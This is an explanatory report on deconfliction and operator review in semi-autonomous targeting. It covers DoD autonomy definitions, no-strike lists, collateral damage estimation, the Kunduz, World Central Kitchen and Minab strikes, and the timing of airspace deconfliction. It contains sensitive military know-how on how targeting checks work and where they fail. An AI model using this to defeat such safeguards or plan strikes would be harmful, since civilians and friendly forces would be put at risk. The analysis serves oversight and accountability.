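# Deconfliction and Operator Judgement in Semi-Autonomous Targeting

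## What is being checked, and by whom

Deconfliction means checking and arranging military action so that it does not hit or obstruct friendly forces, partners, civilians or protected sites. For example, a staff officer may hold back an artillery mission until a helicopter has left the area, or a liaison officer may pass a hospital's coordinates to an air force. Regional deconfliction is the same work across a theatre of war, among several states' forces and with outside parties such as aid agencies.

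Armed forces pair deconfliction with a second safeguard, operator review. In deconfliction, staff check a proposed strike against other people's records of unit positions, flight paths and places that nobody may attack. The operator, who reviews a software recommendation or activates and supervises a weapon, judges whether the software or the analyst has identified the target correctly and whether to strike it now. Both safeguards matter more as software takes over parts of the work between spotting a target and hitting it, an arrangement loosely called semi-autonomous targeting.

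### One target, six steps

US forces pursue a target, such as an enemy radar on a lorry, in six steps: find, fix, track, target, engage and assess.

Finding a target, such as a lorry, means getting the first hint of it from a drone's camera or an intercepted signal. Analysts then fix it by working out exactly where and what it is. A person may already be reviewing a machine's output at this point, since software may have drawn the box round the lorry on the screen and labelled it. Tracking means keeping sensors on the lorry as it moves, without confusing it with another one in traffic.

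Most deconfliction happens in the fourth step, "target", and so does the main act of review, the approval of the strike. Staff choose a weapon and an aim point. They check the no-strike list, a database of sites, such as schools and hospitals, that forces may not attack unless the sites lose their protection. They estimate the harm to civilians nearby, find out where friendly troops and aircraft are, and put the case to whoever has the authority to approve it, often with a military lawyer's advice. Both checks should be repeated in a shorter form just before the crew fires in the "engage" step, because aircraft have moved since the staff last looked and a bus may have pulled up beside the lorry. Afterwards analysts assess what the strike hit, which can expose a mistake that every earlier check missed, in time to correct it before the next strike.

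Deconfliction happens after a target has been identified, so the staff doing it take the identification as given. If an analyst or a program has mistaken a water tanker for a radar lorry, staff who do their own job correctly will check the tanker's coordinates, find no friendly unit or hospital there, and clear the strike.

The time available for checks depends on the kind of strike. In deliberate targeting, planners pick targets in advance, usually days ahead, and the file passes through several offices. Dynamic targeting covers targets that were unforeseen or identified too late for that process, and doctrine describes the six-step sequence mainly for these. A small team may then have to run the same checks in minutes, which makes it more likely that someone skips a look-up or does it badly. In a planned strike, even a careful look-up goes out of date if a building's use changes after the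 planners close the file.

According to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg News report of June 2026, the Pentagon revised its joint targeting doctrine in April 2026 without releasing it, and the latest public edition dates from 2018. Bloomberg's reporters reviewed the changes and found a new chapter on the future of targeting that envisages "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", whereas at present a human initiates them. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions. The two statements can both be true if the first is about the future and the second about today, but they give the human very different roles, and distinguishing those roles requires some definitions.

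### Three kinds of weapon

Most of the vocabulary comes from one document, the US Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012). The Congressional Research Service (2026), which advises the US Congress, points out that states have no agreed definition of their own to use in international talks. Ashton Carter, then deputy secretary of defense, issued the directive in November 2012. The department first amended it in May 2017 and replaced the whole text in January 2023.

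The January 2023 directive is itself due to be replaced. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), of 5 June, gave the Secretary of War (the secretary of defense's current title) until 3 September, 90 days, to issue an update, and required a review every year after that. On 13 August the Department of War's *DoW Issuances*, the public list of its directives, still carried the 2023 text with no changes recorded. In late September Adevărul's *SUA și Rusia au slăbit regulile privind controlul armelor autonome*, a Romanian newspaper's account of Washington Post reporting, said the revision was still under way. No new text had been found by early October, so the 2023 definitions are still the ones to use, though they may soon be replaced.

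The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) defines a semi-autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, is meant to engage only individual targets or specific target groups that an operator has selected. The system may still find, track and identify possible targets, point them out to the operator, rank the ones the operator has chosen, time the shot and steer itself in the final approach to the target. "Fire and forget" missiles also count as semi-autonomous if crews follow procedures that make it likely that only the chosen target is in the seeker's view when the seeker switches on.

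An autonomous weapon system, once activated, "can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". An operator-supervised autonomous weapon system is a subtype designed to let the operator stop an engagement before unacceptable damage occurs, but it does not need anyone's consent to go ahead. Academic writers often speak of a human "in the loop" or "on the loop" instead. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (July 2026) roughly matches "in the loop" to semi-autonomous weapons and "on the loop" to operator-supervised ones.

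Much depends on what counts as a "specific target group". The directive's examples are a particular flight of enemy aircraft, a particular formation of tanks and a particular flotilla. A type or general class of target, such as a model of tank, does not qualify. The distinction is harder to apply when the target moves. In a hypothetical case from Just Security, a brigade launches a drone swarm at a formation of tanks that reconnaissance spotted 20 minutes earlier, but the tanks have scattered to find cover by the time the drones arrive. The directive does not specify whether the swarm may then hunt for single tanks in the area that supposedly belonged to the formation, and it is doubtful that the operator's original choice still covers such a hunt.

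A weapon's category depends on its intended use as well as its hardware. The Altius drones made by the American company Anduril can reportedly carry out a whole mission alone, but Anduril's chief executive said in a 2023 interview that an operator makes the final decision on whether to engage. By his account, a weapon capable of autonomous operation is being used as a semi-autonomous one. The distinction affects oversight because a weapon that is autonomous, or has both modes, normally needs approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding. Purely semi-autonomous weapons need neither approval, and nor do some operator-supervised weapons, such as those that defend a crewed ship or staffed base against incoming missiles. The deputy secretary can also waive the review in cases of urgent military need.

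### Software that recommends, and weapons that strike

A decision-support system is software that finds, ranks or recommends targets and leaves the decision to a person. The best-known example is the Maven Smart System, which US forces use for targeting. The directive covers only weapon systems, so software that recommends targets but does not fire weapons falls outside its definitions and its senior review, even if many strikes begin with its recommendations. Other rules on military AI and on the law of war may still bind the people who use such software.

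What the person has to do changes along with the machine, and the difference shows most clearly when the person does nothing.

| System | Who selects the target | The operator's task | If the operator does nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision-support system | A person, starting from the software's suggestions | Accept or reject each suggestion | No strike follows |
| Semi-autonomous weapon | The operator | Choose the target, then release the weapon | No strike follows |
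| Operator-supervised autonomous weapon | The weapon, after activation | Watch, and stop a bad engagement in time | The weapon engages |
| Autonomous weapon without supervision | The weapon, after activation | Set the limits beforehand | The weapon engages |

Someone who reviews recommendations judges a claim, for instance that a certain building is a command post. In principle, the reviewer has time to ask what the claim is based on, and a distraction delays the decision. An autonomous weapon carries on when its supervisor is distracted, so the supervisor has to notice a problem without a prompt and act before the weapon does. The risk for reviewers is instead that they get so many prompts that they may start approving out of habit.

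In *Defining Autonomy* (2026), written for the Washington research institute CSIS, Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande argue that software which fuses sensor feeds, assigns targets and decides when to strike should itself count as an autonomous weapon system. They have a good point, because the directive's test is whether a human has a further part in selecting and engaging the target, and it is hard to see why it should matter whether the selecting happens inside a drone or on a server. But their proposal would not reclassify most current decision-support software. They too would count only an agent that acts "without further intervention by a human operator", which excludes a program whose user has to approve each target, even if the user approves every one.

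International rules do not currently fill the gap. Adevărul reports that American and Russian delegates pressed for changes to a draft text on autonomous weapons at United Nations talks in Geneva in early September 2026, and that negotiators then dropped a provision that would have required a person to verify AI-identified targets before a strike.

### The authorised envelope

People set limits on any weapon that selects its own targets. These limits cover area, time, type of target and the rules of engagement, which are the orders on when a force may open fire. "Authorised envelope" is a label for these limits and has no legal standing. The directive doesn't use the term, but it requires weapons to complete their engagements within a timeframe and area consistent with the commander's and operator's intentions, or else to break off or get more input from the operator.

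A loitering munition is a small armed drone that circles over an area until it finds a target and then dives into it. A commander might authorise one to attack radar vehicles inside a set area for 40 minutes. If the crew launches it at 2.00 and its sensors detect a matching vehicle inside that area at 2.25, it attacks. If it finds no target by 2.40, the authorisation expires and it must leave or destroy itself harmlessly.

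Under the directive, this munition is an autonomous weapon, or an operator-supervised one if the crew can watch it and call it off. It is not semi-autonomous, because "radar vehicles" is a type of target and nobody selected the particular vehicle it struck. The same drone on the same flight path would have counted as semi-autonomous if an operator had marked that lorry on a screen before launch. The arrangement is not new. Israel's Harpy drone has been able to hunt radar emitters since the early 1990s, and Just Security describes it as arguably autonomous under the American definition.

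An attack can respect every one of these limits and still be a mistake. The vehicle might have been captured by a partner force that now drives it, or it might be parked next to a clinic that is not on any list. The limits on area and time restrict where and when the munition can strike, but they contain no information about either of those facts. Someone has to recognize them before launch or during the flight. The directive calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and the dispute over what that phrase means is largely about cases like these.

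### How people go wrong with automation

Psychologists use the term automation bias for relying on an automated output more than its accuracy warrants. For example, a shopper might pay whatever total the till displays, although it has overcharged her twice this month. They call the opposite error algorithm aversion, which is rejecting an automated output that should have been accepted. For example, a driver whose satnav once sent him on a pointless detour may ignore it when it correctly warns him of a closed bridge.

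Too much trust in automation can lead to two kinds of error. A commission error is acting on wrong automated advice, as when a driver following his satnav turns the wrong way into a one-way street. In targeting, an operator makes this error by approving a strike on the mislabelled water tanker. An omission error is failing to act because the automation gave no warning, as when a writer leaves a misspelt word in a letter because the spellchecker did not underline it. An operator makes this error by letting a strike go ahead beside a clinic because no alert appeared.

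The catch rate is the share of wrong recommendations that a reviewer stops. If a spellchecker proposes 20 bad corrections and the writer refuses 15 of them, her catch rate is 75 per cent. The figure can mislead on its own, because a useless reviewer who refuses everything scores 100 per cent. One also needs to know how many good recommendations the reviewer refuses. The catch rate also excludes omission errors, such as a warning that never appeared, because the reviewer had no recommendation to refuse.

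Let W be the number of wrong recommendations, d the share of them that deconfliction stops, and c the operator's catch rate on the rest. After both safeguards, the number that end in a strike is W × (1 − d) × (1 − c). To use invented figures, if 100 recommendations are wrong, deconfliction stops 60 per cent of them and the operator catches half of the rest, 20 end in a strike.

The weakest assumption in this calculation is the value of c, the operator's catch rate. A rate measured on all wrong recommendations may not hold for those that survive deconfliction, because those may be exactly the cases where the records are wrong and the operator is looking at the same records. If the operator caught only a tenth of them, 36 bad strikes would remain instead of 20, even with both safeguards in place and everyone following procedure.

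The directive sets no numerical limit on unintended engagements. It aims to reduce them to "acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives", and states that this does not mean seeking the lowest possible risk by never engaging. It leaves minimum thresholds of risk and reliability to be set under a senior official's oversight. Whatever level that official accepts, checking whether a force meets it requires knowing d and c. Deconfliction and operator review are both offered as safeguards, so how much error can each remove?

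## Checking a target against protected sites and people

Deconfliction can remove an error only if someone's records contradict it, so the result for protected sites depends on who keeps the records, how old they are and who checks them before the shot. The Pentagon has released enough of its procedure for outsiders to trace how it checks a target. The most detailed source used here is the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *No-Strike and the Collateral Damage Estimation Methodology* (2015), an instruction to US commands. A later edition has replaced it, so some of its figures may have changed.

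A planned target passes through seven steps.

| Step | Question | Who usually answers it |
|---|---|---|
| Nomination | Is this worth striking? | Intelligence analysts and planners |
| Vetting | Is the intelligence right? | Intelligence agencies |
| Validation | Would a strike be lawful, permitted and useful? | Targeting staff and military lawyers |
| No-strike check | Is it on the list of protected sites? | The regional command's targeting staff |
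| Collateral damage estimate | Who and what else would the weapon harm? | A trained analyst |
| Approval | Is the expected harm acceptable? | A commander, or someone more senior |
| Last check | Has anything changed? | Headquarters staff and the crew |

### Is the intelligence right, and is the strike lawful?

A target starts as a suggestion. An analyst who thinks a building is a naval headquarters opens an electronic target folder. Popular Science's *The Pentagon won't say why its targeting manual was released online* describes this file as the evidence that a building is, for example, a weapons cache and not a general store. The first suggestion filters out very little, because the person making it already believes it. "Nomination" can mean this suggestion or a later, more formal step. *Lifting the Fog of Targeting* (Ekelhof, 2018) lists the parts of target development as analysis, vetting,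 validation, nomination and prioritisation, so in that scheme a target reaches the commander's list only after vetting and validation.

Vetting is a second opinion on the intelligence. Agencies such as the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) read the folder and its sources and judge whether the evidence supports what the analyst has written. They can catch a mistyped coordinate or a claim that rests on one weak report, but not a change on the ground that nobody has reported to them. They may also have to work fast. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *CJCSI 3370.01B* (2016), the companion instruction on developing targets, added a timeframe for "expedited" vetting.

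During validation, staff check the target against the campaign's objectives, the law of war and the rules of engagement to decide whether the commander may strike it and has a reason to. They may find that the target is a power station the rules put off limits, or a depot that no longer matters to the campaign. But they work from the vetted description. If the file mistakenly describes a building as a naval headquarters, a lawyer will correctly advise that a naval headquarters is a lawful target, even though the building isn't one.

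Early mistakes can therefore carry through to later stages of targeting. Ekelhof, who spoke to more than fifty military practitioners, estimates that intelligence staff do roughly 85 to 90 per cent of targeting work. Yet *The overlooked importance of intelligence analysis in IHL*, an article in the International Review of the Red Cross, observes that discussions of compliance with the law of war rarely touch on intelligence analysis until an attack has caused unexpected civilian harm.

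### The no-strike list

Each regional command keeps a no-strike list for its part of the world. In 2015 the list was stored in the Modernized Integrated Database (MIDB), the national database that also held records of military facilities. Every facility in it has a numerical code for its function, such as 43410 for a hospital or 49610 for a civilian primary or secondary school. The more sensitive of two categories includes schools, hospitals, embassies, places of worship, refugee camps and dams, and the other includes housing, markets and most power stations.

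Staff can start a no-strike list by searching the database for every facility with a protected code. This finds a school only if somebody has coded it as a school. If its record still has the code for a naval barracks, the search will miss it, and staff may nominate it as a target because of the same record. The instruction requires staff to compare the no-strike list with the target lists whenever either changes, and to check each dynamic target against the no-strike list. This will catch a hospital that appears on both lists, but not a school that appears only on the target list.

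The no-strike check works well at preventing a force from choosing or hitting a site it already knows it must protect, but it gives almost no help with sites the force doesn't know about. Commands can reduce this gap by adding sites to the no-strike list before anyone has verified them, which the instruction describes as prudent when a site is at risk. If they added too many unverified sites, however, some would wrongly shield military targets.

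The procedure handles changes of use unevenly. If fighters take over a clinic, the command can add a second, "hostile" code to its record and move it to the target list, normally with the regional commander's approval. Troops under fire from the clinic don't have to wait for these steps. If the clinic shows no sign of returning to medical use after 12 months, staff should remove the protected record. When a barracks becomes a school, someone has to notice the change and nominate the building for protection, but the people in the school have no reason to know that the protected list exists.

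The 2015 instruction covers protected sites inside military bases. Staff must assume that such a site has a protected function unless they have confirmed otherwise, and must map and code it separately from the base.

### Estimating harm to people nearby

Next, an analyst estimates collateral damage, meaning unintended harm to people and objects that are not lawful targets. The method has five questions. Has someone positively identified the target? Are any protected people or sites within range of the weapon's effects? Would a different weapon, or a different way of using the same one, reduce the harm? If not, how many civilians will the strike probably kill or injure? Would that harm be excessive compared with the expected military gain, or does someone more senior need to decide?

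To answer the second question, the analyst draws a hazard area round the target. Its radius depends on the weapon's effects and on how far from the target it might land. Let CE be the distance from the aim point within which 90 per cent of the weapons fall, and TLE the distance from the recorded coordinates within which the true position lies 90 per cent of the time. The combined error, TE, is

TE = √(CE² + TLE²).

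For example, if CE is 6 metres and TLE is 8 metres, TE is 10 metres. Both inputs concern position, so the formula does not account for the chance that the building at that position is not what the file describes.

If nothing protected lies inside the hazard area, the estimate is "low" and the analysis stops. Otherwise the analyst moves to the next of five levels and tries tighter restrictions on the weapon, such as burying the warhead before it explodes. At the first three levels, the goal is to keep the chance of seriously wounding an unprotected person standing in the open below 10 per cent. At the fourth, it is to keep structural damage to nearby buildings below 1 per cent. At the fifth, the analyst estimates casualties from population-density tables, and if the result exceeds the limit for that operation, a higher authority decides.

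This careful work can stop a strike on a real command post when a full apartment block stands next door. But according to the instruction's footnote on positive identification, most collateral damage incidents result from misidentified targets. The analyst doesn't identify the target and only confirms that someone else has. The most elaborate calculation in the process therefore addresses the less common cause of harm, though that cause may be less common because analysts do the calculation.

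The method also leaves out weapon malfunctions, secondary explosions and unpredictable passers-by, including cars on the road. The analyst has to estimate how many civilians are inside a target building if the records show that it has both military and civilian uses, but not if they show only a barracks.

Commands should use imagery no more than 90 days old, or up to 180 days old with a waiver if intelligence shows no sign of change. An analyst who can't meet the 90-day limit has to tell the commander about the added risk. The limit applies to imagery used for the estimate, and the instruction specifies that it does not set a standard for refreshing the database. When time is short, a forward observer or aircrew can do a spoken "field" version of the estimate, which the instruction describes as a degraded mode with more risk.

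### Approval and the last check

The approving commander sees the target's purpose, the damage estimate and the lawyer's advice. Some sensitive targets go to the secretary of defense or the president for approval. Senior people can refuse a strike that is lawful but not worth the deaths or the diplomatic trouble. They are less able to notice that a building has changed hands, because they usually see a summary of other people's work.

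Before the attack, staff must check the target against the latest no-strike list, and someone must positively identify it again. How much the new identification can add depends on the weapon. A crew circling with a camera may see a bus arrive, but a ship's crew launching a cruise missile at a building far inland can't see the building and has to rely on whoever last looked at it.

### How aid agencies get onto the list

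Armed forces often learn about hospitals, food stores and convoys from the people who run them. Under humanitarian notification, an aid agency sends a force the coordinates of its buildings and the times, routes and vehicles for its journeys. In several wars, the United Nations' humanitarian office has collected these notices and passed them on. In Gaza, agencies have arranged their movements through the Israeli military's civilian liaison body.

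Under the American instruction, an outside body without access to the database gives its details to a coordinator, who enters them. Commands can expect the details by fax, phone or e-mail, or from a visitor. Useful details include the site's outline, the number of people there and their working hours. After verification and approval, the list has to reach every level of the command, and allies without access to the database may get it by e-mail or from a web page. The instruction warns that delays in passing on changes raise the risk of unintended harm.

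A deconfliction notice could reach headquarters without being passed on to the firing unit. The problem is worse for convoys, because a lorry's coordinates may be correct for less than a minute, while a hospital's may stay correct for years. Someone at the firing unit has to match the notice to the vehicles on the screen.

An acknowledgement means only that an office has received the notice. It is not a promise to hold fire, and the force may later decide that fighters are using the site. Hospitals and aid workers have legal protection whether or not they have told anyone where they are.

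Two attacks on people who had shared their locations show different ways deconfliction can fail. On 3 October 2015 an American AC-130 gunship fired on a hospital run by Médecins Sans Frontières (MSF) in Kunduz, Afghanistan, and killed 42 people. MSF had sent its coordinates again days earlier, and the hospital was on the no-strike list. The US commander in Afghanistan summarised the military's inquiry that November, and Central Command published it the following April. It found that the crew had taken off early without a proper briefing or the no-strike list. They were meant to attack a different building about 400 metres from the hospital. The aircraft's targeting system directed them to an open field, so they chose the nearest large building that seemed to fit the description.

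About a minute before firing, the crew sent the hospital's coordinates to their headquarters. Staff there had the no-strike list but didn't notice the match. MSF telephoned during the attack, but commanders didn't understand their mistake until the firing had ended. Of all the errors in this history, the missed match looks the easiest to prevent with automation, because the records were good and a computer could have compared the two sets of coordinates almost instantly.

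The attack on World Central Kitchen, a food charity, was harder to prevent by matching records. On 1 April 2024 Israeli drones hit three of its cars in Gaza, one after another, and killed seven aid workers. The charity had coordinated the journey with the Israeli military. According to the military's inquiry, published four days after the attack, soldiers had seen a gunman on an aid lorry, and an officer wrongly concluded that the cars leaving the warehouse carried Hamas fighters. Officers had missed messages explaining that the charity's staff would leave by car. The logos on the car roofs did not show up on the drone's camera at night.

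The inquiry called the attack a serious mistake that broke the army's procedures, and the military dismissed two officers. Mark Binskin, a retired air chief marshal who reviewed the Israeli response for the Australian government, also found that controls had failed and thought confirmation bias had probably worsened the misidentification. An alert that the cars matched a registered convoy might have helped, but an officer who believed that gunmen had joined the convoy could have explained it away. In both cases the main findings come from the armed forces that carried out the attack, although the second received some outside scrutiny from Binskin.

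### The school at Minab

At Kunduz and in Gaza, someone in the attacking force had correct information about the people it hit, but at Minab, in southern Iran, the targeting record was wrong.

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war on Iran, missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school. The provincial governor said they struck at about 10.45 in the morning (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reports that two American Tomahawk cruise missiles hit the two-storey building and its grounds.

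The school had once been part of a compound of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC), the most powerful force in Iran's military. According to Amnesty International's analysis of satellite images, cited by Military Times, a wall separating the school from the compound went up between 2013 and 2016. By 2017, according to the Los Angeles Times, builders appear to have finished the walls and separate entrances, and an image from 2018 shows brightly painted walls, a football pitch and playground markings. The school also had a website and was active on social media. IRGC Navy buildings, which Just Security describes as a lawful military target, still stood on the same block, less than 100 yards from the school.

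#### The official record

Official findings are scarce. Stewart and Ali's *Pentagon believes U.S. struck Iran girls elementary school, killing 150* reports that, in the first week, two US officials told Reuters that military investigators thought American forces were probably responsible but had not finished their work. A formal investigation followed, according to Michigan Public's *Pentagon probe points to U.S. missile hitting Iranian school* (2026). Fox News' *Hegseth announces Pentagon probe into deadly strike on Iranian school* records defence secretary Pete Hegseth saying that it would be led by a general from outside Central Command, which runs US operations in the Middle East. He also said that the United States never targets civilians.

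The investigator's findings reached Central Command in April, according to an official quoted in Egypt Independent. The official said the later delay was due to the need to investigate further, because the failures went back years and involved several layers. The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike* relays a more critical account from CNN, that the Pentagon had held up an intelligence review. More than 120 days after the strike, the Associated Press (2026) found that there was still no final accounting. The Pentagon had not published its report by 21 September, although officials told the Los Angeles Times that it had been nearly complete for months.

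In a September report, the United Nations' fact-finding mission on Iran concluded that the United States had not taken every feasible step, as the law requires, to make sure it was attacking a military target, and that this "went beyond negligence". The mission found reasonable grounds to conclude that the strike was a war crime. The Pentagon declined to comment on the report. The American instruction defines feasible precautions by the information reasonably available at the time, which gives commanders some protection if a well-kept database turns out to be wrong. That defence is weaker at Minab because evidence of the change was visible in commercial satellite images and, according to press reports, in the military's own files.

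Counts of the dead vary.

| Reported by | When | Figure |
|---|---|---|
| Stewart and Ali | Early March | 150 students, according to Iran's ambassador to the UN in Geneva |
| Michigan Public | 11–12 March | At least 165 civilians |
| The Philadelphia Inquirer | 11 March | At least 175 people |
| Fox News | March | 168 to 180, according to Iranian officials |
| Military Times | March | At least 168, more than 100 of them under 12, according to UN and Iranian officials |
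| Egypt Independent | July | 168 children and 14 adults, according to Iranian state media |
| Los Angeles Times | September | More than 150 people, including at least 123 children |

Banafsheh Zand, an Iranian-American journalist, told Fox News in March that all the figures came from the Iranian government and that the number of new graves did not match them. The US government had not confirmed a toll by then. Some of the figures count students, some count children and some are totals, which explains part of the difference between them.

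#### What unnamed officials have told reporters

Most of what is known about the cause comes from anonymous sources. Sources briefed on the preliminary findings told CNN that Central Command had created the coordinates from outdated DIA intelligence, according to Military Times. Officials directly involved in the investigation told the Los Angeles Times that at least one analyst had noticed changes at the site as early as 2019 and logged a remark about them. They said the remark was logged in a system that was not connected to the main database, so the school remained classified as an IRGC facility.

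That record then entered the Maven Smart System with other possible targets, and the site came out as a recommended target for the first day. Staff in earlier wars needed hours to prepare target lists. With Maven, much of that work took several minutes, and US forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. Some Central Command staff expected Maven to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence, though nobody has explained why. Palantir, which makes Maven, replied that it is not responsible for the underlying data or for finding its deficiencies, and that there is no evidence its software was at fault.

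Hegseth had cut Central Command's team for reducing civilian harm from ten people to one, and the team did not review the site. Such reviews had been routine in recent years but were not compulsory. The officials did not know whether a review would have raised doubts about the school.

Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* reports a simpler explanation from former military officials, who say people were at fault. In their view, the compound was a deliberate target from a list the US had compiled over decades, whereas AI mostly helps with unknown or moving targets. They say people would also have reviewed the targets in the last 24 to 48 hours before the strike. Ihor Matviyuk, who runs a Ukrainian drone company, told Military Times that the force almost certainly struck coordinates it had been given, though he had no inside knowledge. Lawfare also blames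 a deeply flawed target-selection process.

The former officials are probably right about where the error began. According to published accounts, a person or an office failed to correct the record years before Maven mattered to the strike. But "humans, not AI" oversimplifies the cause. If the investigators' account is correct, software recommended the target, and some people checked it less carefully because they thought the software was checking for them. That would be an omission error, in which they took the target to be sound because no warning appeared. The former officials' point about a final human review describes normal practice, and doesn't establish what any reviewer at Central Command saw or did that week.

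In March, 46 Senate Democrats and then more than 120 House Democrats wrote to the Pentagon. The House members asked whether anyone had used AI, including Maven, to identify the school as a target and, if so, whether a human had verified it. Later that month, Military Times reported that the lawmakers were still waiting for an official explanation. Oliverio (2026), in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*, reported that witnesses at a hearing in Washington on 16 September told Congress that human approval may not be enough to guarantee control over AI-enabled decisions. Minab partly supports the witnesses' concern, because a person can approve a target at every step and still see only the original mistaken information.

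### What would have stopped the strike

If a reviewer had opened the Minab file on 27 February, the name, coordinates and label "IRGC facility" would have given them no reason to object. A second reviewer with the same three facts would have had no more reason to object than the first.

The date when someone last confirmed the building's use would have been more informative. If that date was before the wall went up, the reviewer should have checked a recent picture. Comparing it side by side with the picture used for the original classification would have made the new wall and separate entrance easier to spot. The school's website could also have settled the matter, as could the 2019 remark if it had been in the file.

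The 90-day imagery rule alone may not have been enough. An analyst who checks a recent image for the damage estimate is mainly looking for protected buildings around the target. If the target outline in the file includes the school, the analyst may study the surrounding streets carefully without asking what the painted building inside the outline is for. It is unclear from the officials' account whether anyone looked at a recent image.

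Live video that morning might have shown children arriving, since Saturday is a school day in Iran. But using it would have required a drone or another sensor over the town just before a surprise attack, and someone with the authority to hold back the missiles.

Software could do some of this comparing. After the strike, Palantir added a function to Maven that re-examines the intelligence behind a target and flags inconsistencies. A person familiar with it told the Los Angeles Times that it had already caught some anomalies, which is encouraging, but the source is unnamed and there is no figure for how many errors it missed. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* describes another check suggested by targeting experts, which would automatically compare targets with public services such as Google Maps and send mismatches to a person. A public map can be wrong too,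 and an enemy could add a fake school to one. But whoever mislabelled the building in the military database did not also make the map, so a mismatch would at least have given the reviewer a reason to hold the strike and ask.

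## Keeping friendly forces and partners out of the line of fire

Commanders arrange in advance where friendly forces may be, at what height and at what time, and staff then compare each shot with the latest reports of where everyone is. A list of places to avoid would do little to protect a friendly aircraft, because its recorded position goes out of date in seconds. The plan can fail if people depart from it or never receive it, and the check can fail if reports are late or missing.

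### How a theatre command divides its space

Forces can stay apart by area, by height or by time. Whichever a command chooses, somebody has to wait, go round or ask permission.

| Measure | Separates by | Delay it causes |
|---|---|---|
| Air tasking order | Time and task | Planning starts days ahead, and changes on the day can take minutes or hours |
| Airspace control order | Area, height and time | A new zone must reach every unit before anyone can rely on it |
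| Fire support coordination line | Area | Little beyond the line, but pilots need the ground force's agreement short of it |
| Kill box | Area and height, often for a set period | Little while the box is open, and some minutes to open or close it |
| Restricted zone | Area, often with limits of height and time | Detours and waiting for everyone outside |
| Position tracking | Nothing by itself | None directly, but each position is as old as the last report |
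| Clearance of fires | Whatever applies to the single shot | Often several minutes for each mission |

The air tasking order lists the day's missions with their units, callsigns, times and tasks. American planners usually start on it about three days ahead. The airspace control order lists the routes, refuelling tracks and closed blocks of airspace in force that day. Large air campaigns depend on these orders because a pilot who keeps to both can avoid hundreds of other aircraft without talking to their crews. But the orders only protect aircraft that appear in them, and only from people who have the current version.

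On 14 April 1994, two American F-15s shot down two US Army Black Hawk helicopters over northern Iraq, killing 26 people. TWZ's *Kuwaiti F/A-18’s Triple Friendly Fire Shootdown Gets Stranger By The Day* (2026) recalls the case because the fighter pilots had visually identified the helicopters before firing. They mistook them for Iraqi helicopters. The pilots' flight schedule gave no times for the Black Hawks, and the helicopter crews were transmitting the identification code for a different area. Controllers on an American radar aircraft had known about the helicopters but did not warn the pilots. Any one of these people could have prevented the attack with information that someone on the American side already had.

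The ground commander draws a fire support coordination line on the map some distance ahead of friendly troops. Beyond it, pilots may attack without asking that commander, although they must tell any commander whom the attack might affect. Short of it, they need the ground force's agreement. The commander has to judge how far ahead to draw the line. Troops may advance across a nearby line before every pilot has heard that it has moved. Drawing it farther away makes them safer, but pilots then have to ask before attacking anything in a wide strip of enemy territory. In the last days of the 1991 Gulf War, American ground commanders pushed the line far forward, and air commanders complained that this had spared retreating Iraqi units hours of air attack.

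Kill boxes allow finer control. Each is a rectangle on a shared map grid, with a floor and a ceiling. While a box is open, aircraft may attack ground targets inside it without further coordination, and the artillery may have to hold fire or keep its shells below a set height. Headquarters closes the box when friendly troops approach. The largest cells of the American grid are about 55 kilometres (half a degree of latitude) from north to south, so a small patrol can easily be inside a box that the staff believe is empty. The pilot still has to identify each target in an open box.

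Restricted zones keep fire or traffic out of an area. A commander might draw a no-fire area around a reconnaissance team, or close a block of sky for 20 minutes while a battery shoots through it. But the team may walk out of its no-fire area, or the closure may stay on the map after the battery has finished firing, and crews who keep finding closed zones empty may start flying through them. Keeping helicopters low and jets high works well for separating aircraft from each other, but a howitzer shell fired at a distant target can climb several kilometres and pass through both layers.

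Position tracking shows where friendly units are, but it doesn't keep them apart. Vehicles and aircraft transmit their locations by radio or satellite, and the symbols appear on a shared map. This saves staff from having to ask each unit by voice. The danger is that people may misread an empty area of the map, which can mean that no friendly unit is there, that a unit there has a broken transmitter, or that a unit there belongs to an ally that never had transmitters.

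Clearance of fires is the final check on a particular shot. Staff check the target's location against the known positions of friendly units and the zones in force, consult the unit responsible for that ground, and look for aircraft along the shell's path. In a quiet sector this may take a couple of minutes, or longer if a neighbouring force has to answer. Troops under attack may not have that long, which is one reason commanders clear whole areas in advance by opening kill boxes.

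A single wrong number can also make the check fail. In Afghanistan in December 2001, an American controller changed the battery in his satellite-navigation receiver while calling in a bomber. When the receiver restarted, it displayed his own position, and he passed that on as the target. The bomb killed three American soldiers and several of their Afghan allies. Comparing the target's coordinates with the team's would have exposed the error at once, just as checking the no-strike list would have at Kunduz.

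### A fast aircraft and an old position

Suppose that a battery wants to shell an area, and that its staff may not clear the mission while any friendly aircraft is within 10 kilometres of the area's edge. An aircraft is flying at 240 metres a second, and its position on the staff's map updates every 60 seconds. Between updates it covers

240 m/s × 60 s = 14,400 m = 14.4 km.

If a friendly aircraft's last report placed it just outside the 10-kilometre buffer and it is heading straight for the shelled area, it can cross the buffer and fly 4.4 kilometres into that area before its symbol moves. The staff would have fired on it even though they followed their rule.

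One solution is to update the position more often. The aircraft takes about 42 seconds to cross the buffer, so any shorter interval helps. With updates every 30 seconds, it covers 7.2 kilometres between updates, which leaves 2.8 kilometres to spare. But more frequent reports use more radio capacity, and a crew that transmits more often is easier for an enemy to locate.

The staff could also widen the buffer from 10 to 15 kilometres, which leaves a margin of 600 metres even with updates once a minute. This needs no new equipment, but it delays more fire missions, because gun crews would have to wait for aircraft to clear an area of 707 square kilometres around each aim point instead of 314.

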